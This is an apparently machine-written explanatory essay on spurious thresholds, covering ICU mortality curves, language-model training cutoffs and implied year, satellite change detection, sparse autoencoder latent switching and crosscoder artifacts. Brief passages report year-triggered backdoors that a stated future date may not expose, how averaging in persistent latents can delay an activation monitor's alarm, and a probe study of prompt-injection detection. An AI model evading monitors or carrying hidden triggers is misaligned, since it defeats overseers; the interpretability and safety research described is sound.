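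The treatment records partly confirm this account. In the newest intensive care data, continuous dialysis use rises sharply at a creatinine level of 3 and again at 6, and water and electrolyte use increases around the sodium threshold. But the risk associated with creatinine is highest between 3 and 5, above the first rise in dialysis, so that rise alone can't explain the fall in risk.

The jump in risk at a blood pressure of 80 is harder to explain. If low pressure triggers an effective treatment, risk should drop as pressure falls past 80, but it rises. Treatment might harm patients near the cut-off, or staff might record very low pressures differently. A jump at a round number is good evidence that people caused it, but weaker evidence of how they did so.

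The thresholds may have little to do with physiology. According to *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?*, published cut-points often just mark the middle of the study's patient group. A guideline could therefore base a treatment rule on which patients a study happened to recruit, and that rule would then produce a real difference in deaths for a model to learn.

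Record-keeping can create a jump in the data without any difference in treatment. *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality* (2024) gives the example of the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 for a completely unresponsive patient to 15 for a responsive one. When heavy sedation makes scoring impossible, staff should record sedation as the reason for the missing score, but some enter 3 and others 15. A patient's score could therefore change by 12 points when the patient moves to a unit with a different habit. Recording the reason would remove the false jump and keep a record of the sedation.

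### Accurate predictions and dangerous advice

In a hypothetical example, a hospital has 1,000 patients with a creatinine level of 4 and 1,000 with a level of 6, and its doctors treat only the second group.

| Creatinine | Deaths if untreated | Deaths if treated | Current care | Recorded deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mg/dL | 120 | 60 | no treatment | 120 |
| 6 mg/dL | 300 | 80 | treatment | 80 |

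A model trained on these records predicts a 12 percent risk for the first group and 8 percent for the second. Both predictions are correct and will stay correct for new patients as long as care stays the same. But suppose the hospital has only 1,000 treatment places and starts giving them to the patients with the highest predicted risk. The first group then gets the treatment instead of the second, and total deaths rise from 200 to 360, with 60 in the first group and 300 in the second. Treating everyone would have cut deaths to 140.

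Testing the model on more records wouldn't reveal the danger, because every patient at level 6 in those records received the treatment. A system that treated the curve as causal could do even worse, because it would conclude that raising a patient's creatinine from 4 to 6 prevents deaths. Lengerich and colleagues warn that a purely data-driven system might withhold treatment to keep creatinine high.

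Whether the fall in risk is spurious depends on the reference variable. The fall is real for a manager who wants to know how many patients will die under present care, and smoothing it away would make the forecast worse. But a doctor deciding whom to treat first needs to know each patient's risk without treatment, or better still, how much treatment would change that risk. The model's predicted risk falls where the risk without treatment rises.

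Lengerich and colleagues would keep the scoring systems, since staff need simple rules in an emergency. They propose using the additive models to find suspicious thresholds, comparing these with treatment records, and reassessing the guidelines. In the creatinine case, this might mean offering dialysis to some patients with lower levels, although they say proving a causal link would require prospective studies.

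Developers can also edit an additive model's curves by hand, for example to make risk keep rising with sodium above 150. The edited model would be safer for setting priorities but less accurate on the hospital's records, so a developer who chose models by test accuracy alone would reject it. Developers can't edit a black-box model this way, and smoothing it would only spread the fall in risk over a wider range.

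Some of these jumps also become outdated. In the oldest intensive care records, risk rose sharply between blood urea nitrogen levels of 20 and 35, but the rise is much smaller in recent records, probably because treatment improved. A model trained on the old records would still predict the sharp rise.

### Where the training text ends

The date on which a language model's training text ends can act as a threshold. *Dated Data* (2024) measured models' perplexity, or how badly they predict a text, on newspaper articles from different months. Perplexity began to rise in early 2020, when the last web crawl in the models' training data ended.

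The pandemic also changed the news in early 2020, so this result alone can't show whether the break came from the data or from real events. *DatedGPT* (2026) provides a better test because it trained separate models from scratch with different yearly cut-offs. Each model's perplexity began to rise around its own cut-off, a pattern the pandemic can't explain.

The cut-off also affects which verb tense a model predicts. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave models the words "In [year] there" and compared the probabilities of past forms ("was", "were") with those of present and future forms ("is", "are", "will"). They defined a model's implied current year as the first year for which the past forms were less likely. Across 13 models without instruction training, the implied year differed from the end of the training data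 by an average of 0.85 years.

The training data appear to cause this switch. The open OLMo2 models train in two stages on different collections of text. Between the stages, the implied year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger. Counting which verb forms follow "In [year] there" in the two collections gives a shift from 2020 to 2024.

The models learned a rule much like grue, in which the right word depends on a fixed date. Text written up to 2023 mostly uses the past tense for 2022 and the future tense for 2025, and training rewards a model for doing the same. The rule was correct when the text was written, but the learned boundary between past and future stays where the data ended, so in 2026 the model will still tend to use the future tense for 2025.

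van Adrichem and colleagues also looked for the rule inside the larger OLMo2 model. In layers 4 to 22, at the last token of the year, they found a single direction that carries the distinction between past and future. When they replaced the activation along this direction with the one from another year, the verb changed to suit that year. The same search found no such direction in a randomly initialised network, so the distinction comes from training and not from the format of the numerals. In early layers, the swap also worked more than 90 percent of the time with four-digit numbers that were not dates at all.

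This is good evidence for a learned distinction, but not for an abrupt one. The test years ran from 1000 to 4000, so most of them were far from the cut-off. The implied current year is also just the point where two probability curves cross, and curves can cross even when both change gradually.

Telling a model the date doesn't move the boundary much. After fine-tuning with a prompt that states the current year, the smaller OLMo2 model correctly answered direct questions about the year for 94.6 percent of 351 target years, but its verbs switched at the target year in only 1.7 percent of cases. Among the other models, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 did best on verbs, at 53.3 percent.

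Fine-tuning on text with shifted years had a similar result, in that the stated year followed the shift but the verb switch matched the target in only one of eight models. Van Adrichem and colleagues mention earlier work in which adversaries tied hidden behaviours to the current year. A tester who looks for such behaviours by writing a future date into the prompt may therefore change the year the model states without changing everything else in the model that depends on the date.

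In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tried to detect whether a fact, such as who coaches a football team, had changed since a model's cut-off. They trained linear probes on the hidden states of six models as they answered 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a changed fact higher than an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5.

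The probes scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on questions about all years. But questions about recent years more often concern facts that have changed, so a probe could do well just by detecting the year. When Elbadry and colleagues used only questions about years after the cut-off, the scores fell to between 0.80 and 0.93, and the best layer changed in five of the six models. Some of the original success therefore probably came from detecting the year.

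A model can't have read about events after its training text ended, so the probes' remaining success presumably comes from responding to signs that a fact was likely to change soon. But they do better than a general estimate of how often such facts change. If a user can check only 20 percent of the answers, the probe finds 63 percent of the outdated facts and the general estimate finds 49 percent.

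Features found with sparse autoencoders have the same weakness. In *Forecasting With LLMs*, Merchant and Levy (2026) wanted to stop models from using hindsight when asked to forecast from a past date. Using prediction-market questions, they looked for latents more active when the model gave the eventual outcome than when it gave the favourite at the time. One strong candidate in Google's Gemma 3 was labelled "dates like 2023". They discarded it because all their questions came from 2022 and 2023, so it might have detected the question pool rather than hindsight.

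A label is a weak safeguard, though, and Merchant and Levy kept another candidate labelled "dates and years". Testing the candidates on different tasks, such as predicting company takeovers, was more informative. Of the five they kept for Gemma, only one, labelled "by and before", reduced hindsight when they amplified it.

Sensitivity to a cut-off is a fault only in some uses. The switch in verbs is spurious for someone who wants the correct tense today, but it is useful for estimating when a model's training data ended. On the same 13 models, it was more accurate than perplexity, which was off by an average of 2.71 years.

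### Pseudo-changes in satellite images

Programs that compare two satellite pictures of the same place are supposed to mark what has changed on the ground. They can also produce false detections, which researchers call pseudo-changes, when the sun is lower in the second picture, the grass is brown, or the sensor is different. The usual design passes both pictures through the same network and compares their features. Lighting and season alter the features too, so the program can report a new building where there is none.

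*Feature Spectrum Learning for Remote Sensing Change Detection* (Zang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) removes much of this difference with a Fourier transform, which breaks a picture into waves. A wave's amplitude is its strength, and its phase determines where its crests fall. Overall colour and brightness depend mainly on the amplitudes of the longest waves, while shapes depend on the phases. An earlier method gave one picture the long-wave amplitudes of the other, so both had the same general look but kept their own shapes. Zang and colleagues make this exchange in the first two layers of the network instead of in the pictures themselves, and the network learns during training which amplitudes to exchange.

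They measured success with F1, which combines precision (the share of marked pixels that really changed) and recall (the share of changed pixels that the program marked). On the SVCD dataset, the original network scored 86.0. Exchanging amplitudes in the pictures raised this to 90.4, and the learned exchange inside the network raised it to 95.8. Precision improved by 13 points and recall by 6.5, as expected from a method that mainly removes false alarms.

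The gain was smaller on DSIFN, where the training and test pictures come from different places. F1 rose from 62.0 to 69.9 with the same small network. With the best large network, the method scored only 0.6 points higher than the next-best one.

This method learns from human labels which differences to ignore. If the labellers had marked harvested fields as changes, training would have pushed the network to keep the differences that reveal a harvest.

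Rolih, Fučka and colleagues (2026), in *Make Some Noise*, do without labels. They found that differences between the features of two pictures centre on zero for both changed and unchanged ground, but spread more widely where the ground has changed. They therefore imitate both kinds of difference with random noise. For each picture with features f, they create an altered copy:

altered features = f + ε_irrelevant + M × ε_relevant

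The weaker noise, ε_irrelevant, applies everywhere and represents changes in season and lighting. The stronger noise, ε_relevant, applies only where the mask M is 1, in randomly shaped patches that represent events such as construction or landslides. The network has to recover M from the difference between the original and the copy, so it learns to ignore the weaker noise.

The method uses the data to set the strength of the noise. For each feature channel, the weaker noise starts at the 85th percentile of the differences between the two real pictures. The stronger noise starts at the 98th percentile of the features themselves, and training then adjusts both percentiles. In effect, the method estimates how much the features vary when the reference variable stays the same, and trains the network to respond only to larger differences.

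Across five datasets, the full method's average F1 was 50.6, compared with 36.5 for the best earlier method that used no labels. When Rolih and colleagues left out the weaker noise, F1 fell to 15.6. Unchanged ground then always produced a difference of exactly zero during training, so the network treated almost any difference between real pictures as a change, and its precision was only 9 percent. Even the full method had an average precision of 44 percent, so many of its detections were false.

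The approach assumes that relevant changes are larger than irrelevant ones, but a small new shed might alter the features less than a snowfall does. The approach also estimates irrelevant variation from pairs of pictures that contain some real changes. This matters little when only 3 to 8 percent of pixels have changed, as in four of the datasets, but in the fifth, SYSU, about 22 percent have changed. Some real change may then enter the estimate and make the network less sensitive. Recall was lowest on SYSU, at 52 percent, though that dataset's coarse labels could also be responsible.

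Rolih and colleagues say they treat seasonal changes as irrelevant because most benchmarks do, but they acknowledge that these changes matter in some applications. A farm agency, for example, may want to know exactly when fields turn from green to brown, although a planning office looking for illegal buildings does not need this information.

One solution is to detect changes broadly and let the user filter them afterwards. Rolih and colleagues tried this with a filter that keeps only changes matching a written description. On a dataset where only changes to buildings count, the filter raised F1 from 38.9 to 50.3. It did not consistently help on the other datasets, probably because changes to cropland or the marks of a landslide are hard to describe unambiguously.

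## Sparse features that switch while the activation moves smoothly

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool researchers use to interpret networks, sometimes represents two almost identical activations with different latents. Someone watching the latents then sees a sudden change that didn't happen in the network. This occurs because an SAE can use only a few latents at a time, while many of the quantities it represents vary continuously.

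### How a small budget divides a circle

An SAE's encoder turns an activation v into a code z, which lists the strength of every latent. Its decoder W turns the code back into an approximation of the activation, Wz. Training adjusts both to minimise

average over tokens of ‖v − Wz‖² + c × S(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S(z) measures how heavily the code uses its latents, usually by adding up their strengths, and c sets the size of the penalty. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the K strongest latents for each token. BatchTopK SAEs keep an average of K per token across a batch, so some tokens can have more active latents than others.

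This objective scores each activation's code separately for accuracy and sparsity. It doesn't compare the codes of neighbouring activations, so two neighbours can both have accurate, sparse codes without sharing any latents.

Suppose a network represents a quantity as a position on a circle of radius 1. An SAE has eight latents, with directions spaced 45 degrees apart starting at 0, and only one can be active at a time. The active latent is the one whose direction is nearest the activation, and its strength is the cosine of the angle between the two.

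| Move | Change in activation | Active latent | Change in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° to 2° | 0.035 | 0° throughout | 0.0006 |
| 21.5° to 23.5° | 0.035 | 0°, then 45° | 1.32 |

In the second move, the activation crosses the border at 22.5 degrees. The latent at 0 degrees falls from 0.930 to zero and the one at 45 degrees rises from zero to 0.930, so the code moves by √2 × 0.930, or 1.32. A 2-degree move that doesn't cross a border changes the code by 0.0065 on average. The ratio R at the border is therefore about 200, far above the ratios that Cacioli measured between 9 and 10.

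Variance explained, the usual measure of an SAE's quality, does not reveal this. These eight latents explain 95 percent of the variance, averaged over the whole circle.

A change in the set of active latents doesn't always make the code jump. If two latents can be active and the encoder always finds the best non-negative strengths, the SAE can reconstruct the whole circle exactly. The set of active latents still changes at every multiple of 45 degrees, but the outgoing latent has faded almost to zero by then, so moving from 44 to 46 degrees changes the code by only 0.035.

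Whether the code can jump depends on the type of encoder. In the simplest SAEs, a latent's strength falls continuously to zero, so the code can change steeply but can't jump. TopK encoders, and encoders that cut off every latent below a threshold, can switch off a latent while it is still strong.

### When switching is unavoidable

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) give a general condition for switching. Suppose the activations lie on a smooth surface, and let m be its local dimension at some point, the number of independent directions in which one can move along it. For a circle m is 1, and for a sphere it is 2. Their proposition is that if an SAE reconstructs the activations with low error and its budget K is no larger than m, some neighbourhood of the point contains two activations with different sets of active latents.

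A fixed set of K latents can only reproduce points in a flat region with K dimensions. If the activations spread across more than K dimensions, the set must miss some of them, so an SAE with low error has to change which latents it uses.

This argument, like the proof in the paper's appendix, assumes a budget K smaller than m. When K equals m, whether the latents must switch also depends on the shape. For example, a single latent can reconstruct a straight ray from the origin without switching. The circle with one active latent also has K = m = 1, but it curves away from any single direction, so one latent can't reconstruct all of it.

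The proposition doesn't determine how large the switch is or how near it is to the chosen point. In the circle example, no switch occurs within 22 degrees of 0. Allowing more active latents doesn't guarantee that the set stays fixed, since the SAE with two active latents also switches.

Lubana and colleagues argue that a fixed budget suits language badly. The objective adds up the penalty token by token, which amounts to assuming that codes at different positions are independent and need about the same number of latents. But in the two language models they examined, the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80 percent of the variance in an activation, and the dimension of the activations rose steadily as a text went on. A budget that is large enough at the start of a document may therefore be too small later.

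### Capture, shattering and dilution

A real activation combines many quantities at once, and the SAE has to divide its latents among them. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, model an activation as a sum of points on several manifolds, which are smooth shapes such as curves and surfaces. They describe three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

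- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs the whole manifold, and their strengths vary smoothly along it.
- **Shattering:** each latent covers its own stretch, with almost no overlap, as in the circle example with one active latent.
- **Dilution:** many latents with overlapping ranges share the manifold, and no small group is enough to reconstruct it.

Shattering is the worst case for detecting change, because the code can jump at every border. Under dilution, only some of the active latents change at a given border, so the jump should be smaller. But then no single latent reliably indicates where the activation is on the manifold.

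To see when each outcome occurs, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues built artificial data from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, Möbius strips and helices. Each data point was the sum of points from four of these manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, varying k, the number of latents active for each input, from 3 to 25. Small values of k led to shattering, intermediate values to capture, and large values to dilution.

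The best budget is less clear than the overall pattern. Their capture score was highest at a budget of about 4, but most of these shapes need two to four latents each, so capturing four shapes at once would usually take about ten latents. Another of their measures, based on which latents are active together, gave the clearest groups at budgets of about 8 to 16.

The definition of capture is also strict. It allows only as many latents as there are dimensions in the flat space around the manifold, which is two for a circle. But latent strengths in a standard SAE can't be negative, so two latents can reconstruct less than half of a circle centred on zero. Some failures to capture a manifold may therefore come from the definition rather than from fragmentation.

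They looked for manifolds in Llama-3.1-8B by varying one quantity in a sentence, such as the temperature or the date. The days of the week formed a circle and the years formed a helix. They examined five types of SAE with budgets of about 64 to 256. On average, reconstructing a manifold well took many more latents than the number of dimensions in its flat space, which they interpret as dilution.

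Most of the SAEs divided the years by digit. Some latents responded to the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Going from 1988 to 1989 should mainly affect the first kind, whereas going from 1989 to 1990 should affect both. Measuring change by the number of latents that switch would then show a larger change in 1990, much like the extra response to the numeral 10.

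One remedy is to read latents in groups. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues fitted a statistical model of which latents tend to be active together and which exclude each other. It recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias in Llama without labels, as well as a group for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Comparing the latents' directions worked less well, because two latents can cover neighbouring parts of a curve without pointing the same way. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues call this grouping a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

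### Why a larger dictionary may not help

Adding latents improves the reconstruction but also adds borders. With 16 evenly spaced directions in the circle example, the SAE explains 98.7 percent of the variance instead of 95 percent. But it has twice as many borders, and a 2-degree move across one changes the code by 1.39 instead of 1.32.

The extra latents may also crowd out other features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of dividing N latents among features:

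total loss = Σ pᵢ × Lᵢ(nᵢ)

Here pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, nᵢ is the number of latents assigned to it, and Lᵢ is the loss that remains. A feature that is either present or absent needs only one latent, and more wouldn't help. A circle can keep using more latents, because each one lets the SAE cover it with slightly smaller pieces. When Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on a circle, the loss kept falling until the SAEs had dozens of latents.

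They assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α) and that the loss on each feature falls as n^−β. The number of features an SAE discovers then grows in proportion to N if β is larger than α, but only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) if β is smaller. For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large would discover only about five times as many features. In one of their simulations, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features because one very common manifold took up so many of the latents.

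Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of the manifolds. The problem appeared when every point was equally far from the origin. When the distance varied, as it would if a feature could be weak or strong, the SAEs stopped benefiting from additional latents at about two per dimension. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic and the strongest argument against the problem occurring in practice.

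Michaud and colleagues also tried to estimate α from Google's public Gemma Scope SAEs, where latent frequency falls with rank at a slope between −0.57 and −0.74. They take this to suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But their formula gives the slope as −(1+α), which would make α negative and favour the harmless case. They leave the question open, and the estimate is weak either way because the frequency of latents may differ from the frequency of features.

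### Using the order of the text

Several newer methods try to use token order to make codes steadier, but they address a slightly different problem from the one on the circle. Support switching concerns activations that are close together as vectors, while these methods relate activations from nearby tokens in a text, even though those activations may be far apart as vectors. The reference variable is usually something that lasts for many tokens, such as the subject of a passage, and the methods aim to stop its latents from flickering at every word.

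Lubana and colleagues' Temporal Feature Analysis splits each activation into a predictable part and a novel part, and requires only the novel part to be sparse. An attention module computes the predictable part by comparing the current activation with earlier ones and taking a weighted average of their codes. The method subtracts this from the activation and uses an ordinary sparse encoder to describe the remainder, which is the novel part.

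When trained on activations from the small language model Gemma-2-2B, the method reconstructed them about as well as ordinary SAEs. The predictable part made up roughly three quarters or more of the reconstruction's length. But the novel part explained 64 to 66 percent of the variance on its own, compared with 11 to 17 percent for the predictable part. This would be expected if the predictable part describes a slowly changing background.

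**Temporal SAEs.** Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the ordinary encoder but change its training. They reserve 20 percent of the latents for high-level content and add a loss that makes the codes of neighbouring tokens similar. In one direction, the loss for a pair of tokens is

−log [exp(similarity to the previous token) ÷ Σ exp(similarity to the previous token of each pair in the batch)]

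The denominator keeps training from making all the codes identical, because it requires a token's high-level code to resemble its neighbour's more than it resembles codes from other texts. When Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues replaced this comparison with a simple penalty on differences between neighbours, the high-level latents became less smooth and carried less information about the subject of the text.

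Pairing each token with a random earlier one from the same passage, instead of the previous one, made the latents better for identifying the passage but worse for identifying parts of speech.

**Persistent SAEs.** Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, give each latent its own memory. The encoder produces a sparse activation strength aₜ at each token, and the latent's state hₜ is a running average:

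hₜ = λ × hₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) × aₜ

The decoder uses the states to reconstruct the activation. Each latent has its own λ, which training raises if keeping past state helps the reconstruction and lowers if it doesn't. The median λ was about 0.13 in Pythia-160M, a very small language model, so a typical latent keeps only about 13 percent of its state from one token to the next. Latents in larger models kept more, with a median λ of 0.34 in Pythia-12B.

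Some evidence suggests that this persistence exists even without the method. In ordinary SAEs, after a latent fired, later activations continued to point partly in its direction. This lasted longer in real documents than in sequences of sentences from unrelated documents. But using the previous token's latents improved reconstruction only slightly, removing less than 1 percent of the remaining error.

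The memory also makes the code less sparse. The encoder activates about 22 latents per token, but around 500 have a state above zero because of earlier tokens. Most of these states are weak, and the reconstruction was only slightly worse when the decoder used just the 20 strongest.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) averages the activations over each conversation turn and trains an SAE on the averages. This removes all variation within the turn, so a long answer gets a single set of latents.

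The average can reveal properties that no single word carries. In one example from Der and colleagues, a chatbot wrongly answers that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged SAE had active latents for incorrect answers to number puzzles, while the ordinary SAE's top latents covered only digits and arithmetic. The researchers chose their examples by hand to illustrate this contrast, so the examples don't show how often it occurs.

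The SAE can't reconstruct individual tokens, however. Its squared error on them was 1.8 times their average squared length, which is worse than always predicting zero. A nested version, which trains half the latents on turn averages and the full set on single tokens, reduced this ratio to 0.167, close to the ordinary SAE's 0.162.

Averaging by turn also creates an artificial boundary. If a user sends the same text as two messages instead of one, the method produces two codes, which may differ even if the subject develops gradually.

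### Do the steadier codes follow real events?

A steady code is useful only if it still changes when the reference variable does. Lubana and colleagues tested this with 50 short stories that OpenAI's GPT-5 had written with clear boundaries between events. They compared the codes of every pair of tokens within each story. The predictable codes were much more similar for tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events. The novel codes and ordinary SAE codes had low similarity in both cases.

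This result is hard to interpret because tokens from the same event are also closer together on average. A code that averaged the last few words would partly pass the test even if it didn't respond to events. A stricter test would compare equally distant pairs of tokens, some spanning a real boundary and others spanning a placebo boundary in the middle of an event.

Lubana and colleagues also used a Fourier transform along the text to split the activations into slow and fast parts with equal energy. They then measured how closely the pattern of similarities in each code matched the pattern in each part, on a scale from 0 to 1.

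| Code | Similarity to slow part | Similarity to fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
| Novel code | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Predictable code | 0.75 | 0.18 |

Ordinary SAEs therefore represent some slow content, but they mix it with faster changes. The predictable code scores high partly because the method computes it as a weighted average of earlier tokens, which usually varies slowly.

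Splicing unrelated passages together provides a more direct test, because the experimenter knows exactly where the subject changes. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an encyclopedia article on *Animal Farm* and an algebra question. The eight most active latents of their Temporal SAE changed clearly at the joins and were fairly steady in between. In a similar text, an ordinary SAE's top latents fluctuated at almost every token and were active in all the passages.

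Some of the Temporal SAE's latents kept firing after a join, in passages on unrelated subjects. Although training encourages latents to stay on, a trained Temporal SAE encodes each token separately and has no memory of the previous one, so it can only respond to something in the current activation. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues suggest that the language model itself was still carrying information from the earlier passage. The latents might also have responded to something in the new passage that their labels didn't mention. Running the later passage on its own would help distinguish these explanations, because any leakage from the earlier passage should then disappear.

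The same reasoning doesn't apply to Persistent SAEs, whose states carry earlier activations forward. Luo and colleagues joined four sentences on biology, physics, business ethics and government, and measured the gap between the average similarity within a sentence and the average similarity between sentences. The gap was 0.57 for the Persistent SAE's slowest 1 percent of latents and 0.14 for a Temporal SAE's high-level latents. But it was only 0.03 when they used the same slow latents' activation strengths without the running average.

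Luo and colleagues conclude that the states accumulate weak evidence about the subject over several tokens. This may be right, but a running average makes neighbouring tokens similar whatever the text is about, and the figures come from a single sequence. Here too, placebo boundaries within a text on one subject would show how much of the gap comes from averaging.

In a more convincing experiment, they trained a simple classifier to identify the current subject in spliced texts and tested it on different documents. When the classifier could use only a small share of the latents, the slowest ones worked nearly as well as those chosen using the subject labels. Random latents did much worse, so the slow latents carry information about the subject.

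### What the smoothness measure rewards

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues introduced a measure of smoothness that Luo and colleagues also use. For each latent that is active somewhere in a text, it takes the largest value over all neighbouring tokens of

|zₜ − zₜ₋₁| ÷ ‖vₜ − vₜ₋₁‖

and then averages over latents and texts. A lower score means a smoother code. Dividing by the change in the activation means that a latent isn't penalised for responding when the model's own state changes a lot. In the circle example, this ratio is about 27 for the latent that switches off at the border, but only 0.017 for the active latent when the activation moves from 0 to 2 degrees.

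The table shows the scores from both papers.

| Latents | Pythia, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues | Gemma, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues | Pythia, Luo and colleagues | Gemma, Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE, all | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Temporal SAE, high-level | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Temporal SAE, low-level | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Persistent SAE, slow, states | – | – | 0.05 | 0.03 |
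| Persistent SAE, slow, before averaging | – | – | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Persistent SAE, fast, states | – | – | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The two papers' results for Temporal SAEs match on Gemma but differ on Pythia. In the original paper, Pythia's high-level latents were smoother than the low-level ones, but in the version Luo and colleagues trained themselves, they were less smooth. The training method may therefore not reliably produce smooth latents in every model.

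The scores of the time-aware methods should also be interpreted differently from those of ordinary SAEs. Temporal SAEs train their high-level latents to be similar at neighbouring tokens, which is close to what the measure tests. In a Persistent SAE, each update moves a latent's state a fraction (1 − λ) of the way from its old value to the latent's new activation strength, which is only a tenth of the way when λ = 0.9. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the slow states are smooth "partly by construction". Before averaging, the same latents are less smooth than those of an ordinary SAE.

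The measure also doesn't check whether a change was appropriate, so a latent that barely reacts to anything gets an excellent score. The score depends on the scale of a latent's strengths too. If a designer halves the strengths and doubles the length of the latent's decoder direction, the reconstruction stays the same but the score halves.

The main danger is that enforced smoothness can hide a real event. For example, if a Persistent SAE latent with λ = 0.9 fires at strength 1 throughout an important phrase, and a monitor raises an alarm when the state reaches 0.5, the phrase has to last seven tokens to set off the alarm. A one-token phrase would raise the state to only 0.1. With λ = 0.99, the phrase would have to last 69 tokens. Averaging over a turn has a similar effect, since a ten-token passage gets only 5 percent of the weight in a 200-token turn.

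Luo and colleagues tested this on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads. They trained classifiers to detect an injection at the last token of the text that might contain one. The fast latents and ordinary SAEs gave the strongest signals there. When they applied the same classifiers to tokens up to 350 positions later, those signals faded towards chance, while the slow latents still gave a clearer one. A monitor that has to detect an injection immediately and keep detecting it until the agent acts would therefore benefit from both kinds of latent.

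The slow latents' success at long distances probably doesn't come only from the SAE's memory. The largest λ among the examples that Luo and colleagues list for Gemma is 0.918, so a state loses half its strength in about eight tokens and has practically none left after 350. Such a latent's later signal has to come from new activations, which suggests that the language model was still representing the injection or something related to it. A latent with λ close to the maximum of 0.999, however, could carry the signal that far from memory alone.

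### Telling a switch in the tool from a switch in the model

When a latent switches, the first thing to check is how far the activation moved. If it moved no further than in other steps of the same size, the switch comes from the SAE. Cacioli found that activations move unusually far between 9 and 10, so a switch there at least partly reflects something in the model, though the SAE might still exaggerate it.

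Comparing several SAEs, a form of Buckner's triangulation, can also help. When Bhalla, Fel and colleagues compared their Llama SAEs, the individual latents matched poorly, but the SAEs largely agreed on how positions along a manifold relate to each other. This suggests that the manifold belongs to the model, while the borders between latents depend on the SAE. Agreement is weaker evidence when the SAEs share a design, because they might all divide the manifold in the same way. The problem also affects crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on two models at once, because a border between latents can look like a difference between the models.

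To test whether the model uses the continuous quantity, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues moved Llama's activations step by step along a path, for example from low temperatures to high ones, and recorded the probabilities of words such as "cold", "warm" and "hot". The probabilities changed smoothly. The researchers used only five to ten points between neighbouring averages, so they could have missed a very narrow jump, but the model clearly didn't treat temperature as a set of separate categories.

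Lubana and colleagues tried something similar with their predictable codes. They gave a model a long random walk through a network of words, and the model learned from it which words were connected. They then replaced the code for the current word with the code for another word. For four of the nine words, the model's predictions changed to fit the new position. No other type of code allowed such an edit. So the predictable code captures something the model uses, at least in some cases.

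A later layer can also turn a smooth activation into an abrupt decision. If the model must answer "cold" or "warm", its most likely answer must change somewhere along the path, even if the activation and both probabilities change gradually. That switch matters to anyone predicting the model's behavior, but an SAE trained on the earlier layer won't necessarily have a border in the same place.

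## False new features when two models are compared

Researchers also use sparse codes to compare two models. Developers usually build a chatbot by training a base model to predict ordinary text and then fine-tuning it, or training it further, on a smaller set of examples such as conversations. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training, so it probably changes only a limited part of the model. A researcher who finds that part has much less to examine. Fine-tuning can also introduce faults, such as a tendency to flatter users.

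Here the reference variable is how strongly each model represents a concept. A detected change is spurious if the tool reports that fine-tuning created a concept the base model already had.

### One code and two decoders

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder for such comparisons in 2024. Both models read the same text, and a single encoder turns their two activations into one sparse code, with a strength fⱼ(x) for each latent j. Each model has its own decoder, so every latent has a base direction Bⱼ and a chat direction Cⱼ:

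base reconstruction(x) = Σ fⱼ(x) × Bⱼ + constant

chat reconstruction(x) = Σ fⱼ(x) × Cⱼ + constant

As with an ordinary SAE, training balances reconstruction error against sparsity. The original crosscoder uses an L1 penalty, which charges for the strength of each latent multiplied by the lengths of its two directions:

penalty(x) = μ × Σ fⱼ(x) × (‖Bⱼ‖ + ‖Cⱼ‖)

If the base model has no use for a latent, training should shrink Bⱼ towards zero. Researchers therefore compare the two lengths:

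Δⱼ = ½ × [1 + (‖Cⱼ‖ − ‖Bⱼ‖) ÷ max(‖Cⱼ‖, ‖Bⱼ‖)]

Δ is 1 when the base direction has zero length, 0.5 when the two directions are equally long, and 0 when the chat direction has zero length. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call a latent "chat-only" if Δ is at least 0.9, which means its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. They call a latent "shared" if Δ is between 0.4 and 0.6, and "base-only" if Δ is at most 0.1.

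A concept that only the chat model has should produce a chat-only latent. Minder and colleagues found two ways the L1 penalty can also produce a chat-only latent for a concept that both models have.

### Complete Shrinkage

Suppose fine-tuning makes an existing concept four times as strong. On texts that involve the concept, it now adds a vector of length 1 to the chat activation, compared with 0.25 in the base activation. Let the latent fire at strength 1 on these texts, and let μ be 0.6. If training gives the base direction a length s, the base model's share of the loss is

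(0.25 − s)² + 0.6 × s

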